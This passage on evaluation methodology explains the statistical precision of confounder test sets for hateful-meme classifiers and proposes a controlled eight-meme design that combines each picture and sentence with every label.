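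A confounder test score doesn't estimate a classifier's error rate on a real platform, because test makers deliberately include many confounders to make a rare failure measurable. Suppose a text-only classifier wrongly flags every harmless meme that puts a hateful meme's words over a new picture. If such memes make up 1% of what people post, this weakness adds at most one percentage point to the classifier's overall error rate, though they could quickly become more common if users learn to exploit it. Estimating how many errors the weakness causes now requires a separate sample of ordinary memes, labelled under the same definition of hate.

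### How precise 100 pairs are

Small sets add random error to all of this. If a classifier solves a share p of n independent pairs, an approximate 95% interval for its true rate is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model flips its answer correctly on 35 of 100 pairs, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points and the 95% margin of error is about 9 points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 44%. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take about 970 pairs.

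The margin-of-error formula is unreliable when the measured flip rate is close to 0% or 100%. If a classifier never changes its label in 100 pairs, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the test can't rule out a small effect of the picture. A classifier that changes its label 3% of the time would also produce no flips in about 5% of such tests.

By the same formula, the best correct flip rates that Saha and colleagues report for models before further training have margins of error of about 4 points on 457 MuPHI pairs and 3 points on 1,050 Hateful Memes pairs. Srikanth and Rudinger's figure for each kind of premise edit comes from only 50 examples, so the interval around their 42% is wide, roughly 28% to 56%, but still well below the 90% for the easiest edit.

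Comparing text and image confounders is harder, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose a classifier solves 45 of 100 text pairs and 35 of 100 image pairs. If the pairs come from different memes, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 23 points, so there may be no gap.

Using the same 100 hateful memes for both kinds of edit can make the comparison much more precise, because memes that are hard in both versions no longer add noise. Suppose the classifier solves both pairs for 30 memes, only the text pair for 15, only the image pair for 5 and neither for the other 50. The rates are still 45% and 35%, but the interval for the difference now runs from about 1 to 19 points.

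These intervals assume that the memes are a random sample of the memes we want to draw conclusions about. They don't account for errors from wrong labels, variation between training runs or a biased choice of memes. For example, a thousand pairs of memes about politicians would give a precise result only for memes about politicians.

### A better design

The tumbleweed example can be extended to address most of these problems. The first four memes below are all the combinations of two pictures and two sentences. The other four are controls, each of which changes one part of a meme without changing its label:

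| Image | Words | Correct label | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbleweed | "look how many people love you" | mean | original |
| People | "look how many people love you" | harmless | image changed |
| Tumbleweed | "look how many people hate you" | harmless | text changed |
| People | "look how many people hate you" | mean | both changed |
| Empty stadium | "look how many people love you" | mean | control for image |
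| Tumbleweed | "look how many people adore you" | mean | control for text |
| A different crowd | "look how many people love you" | harmless | control for image |
| People | "look how many people adore you" | harmless | control for text |

As before, no additive classifier can get all of the first four right. Counting repetitions doesn't help, because each picture and each sentence appears once with each label. A classifier that labels every altered meme harmless fails when both parts change, and also fails on the empty stadium and "adore".

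Testers should score the four combinations and the controls separately, because an image-only classifier could get six of the eight memes right, and one that never changes its label would pass every control. A set should count as solved only if the classifier labels all four combinations correctly. The controls then show how often the classifier changes its label when it shouldn't.

The edits should be as similar in difficulty as possible. Ordinary objects and common words are better than celebrities, and people could rate in advance how noticeable each change is. Testers should also ask the model, in separate conversations, what each picture shows and what each sentence means. They could then report results for all sets and for only those in which the model interpreted both pictures and both sentences correctly. The restricted result excludes many errors caused by missing knowledge, but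 it may also favour easier memes, so neither result is enough alone.

All eight memes in a set must stay out of the training data, so that memorised sentences can't create a gap. For large models trained on web data, this probably means making new memes and keeping them private until the test. The classifier should receive one meme at a time, without any indication of which others are in its set.

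Researchers should publish which memes belong together, how many are hateful, and how often the classifier labelled both memes in a pair correctly, gave them the same label, or swapped their labels. Even basic counts can be wrong. *MARMOT* says Hateful Memes has 5,000 hateful and 5,000 harmless memes, but Lippe and colleagues count only 3,050 hateful memes among the 8,500 for training. Even if all the remaining 1,500 were hateful, the total would be only 4,550.

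With 500 sets, the margin for a score of 35% would be about 4 points. The test would need 4,000 memes, which would take annotators 1,800 hours at the 27 minutes per meme that Hateful Memes took. It would probably take longer, because pictures and sentences that work in all four combinations are harder to find than a single confounder.
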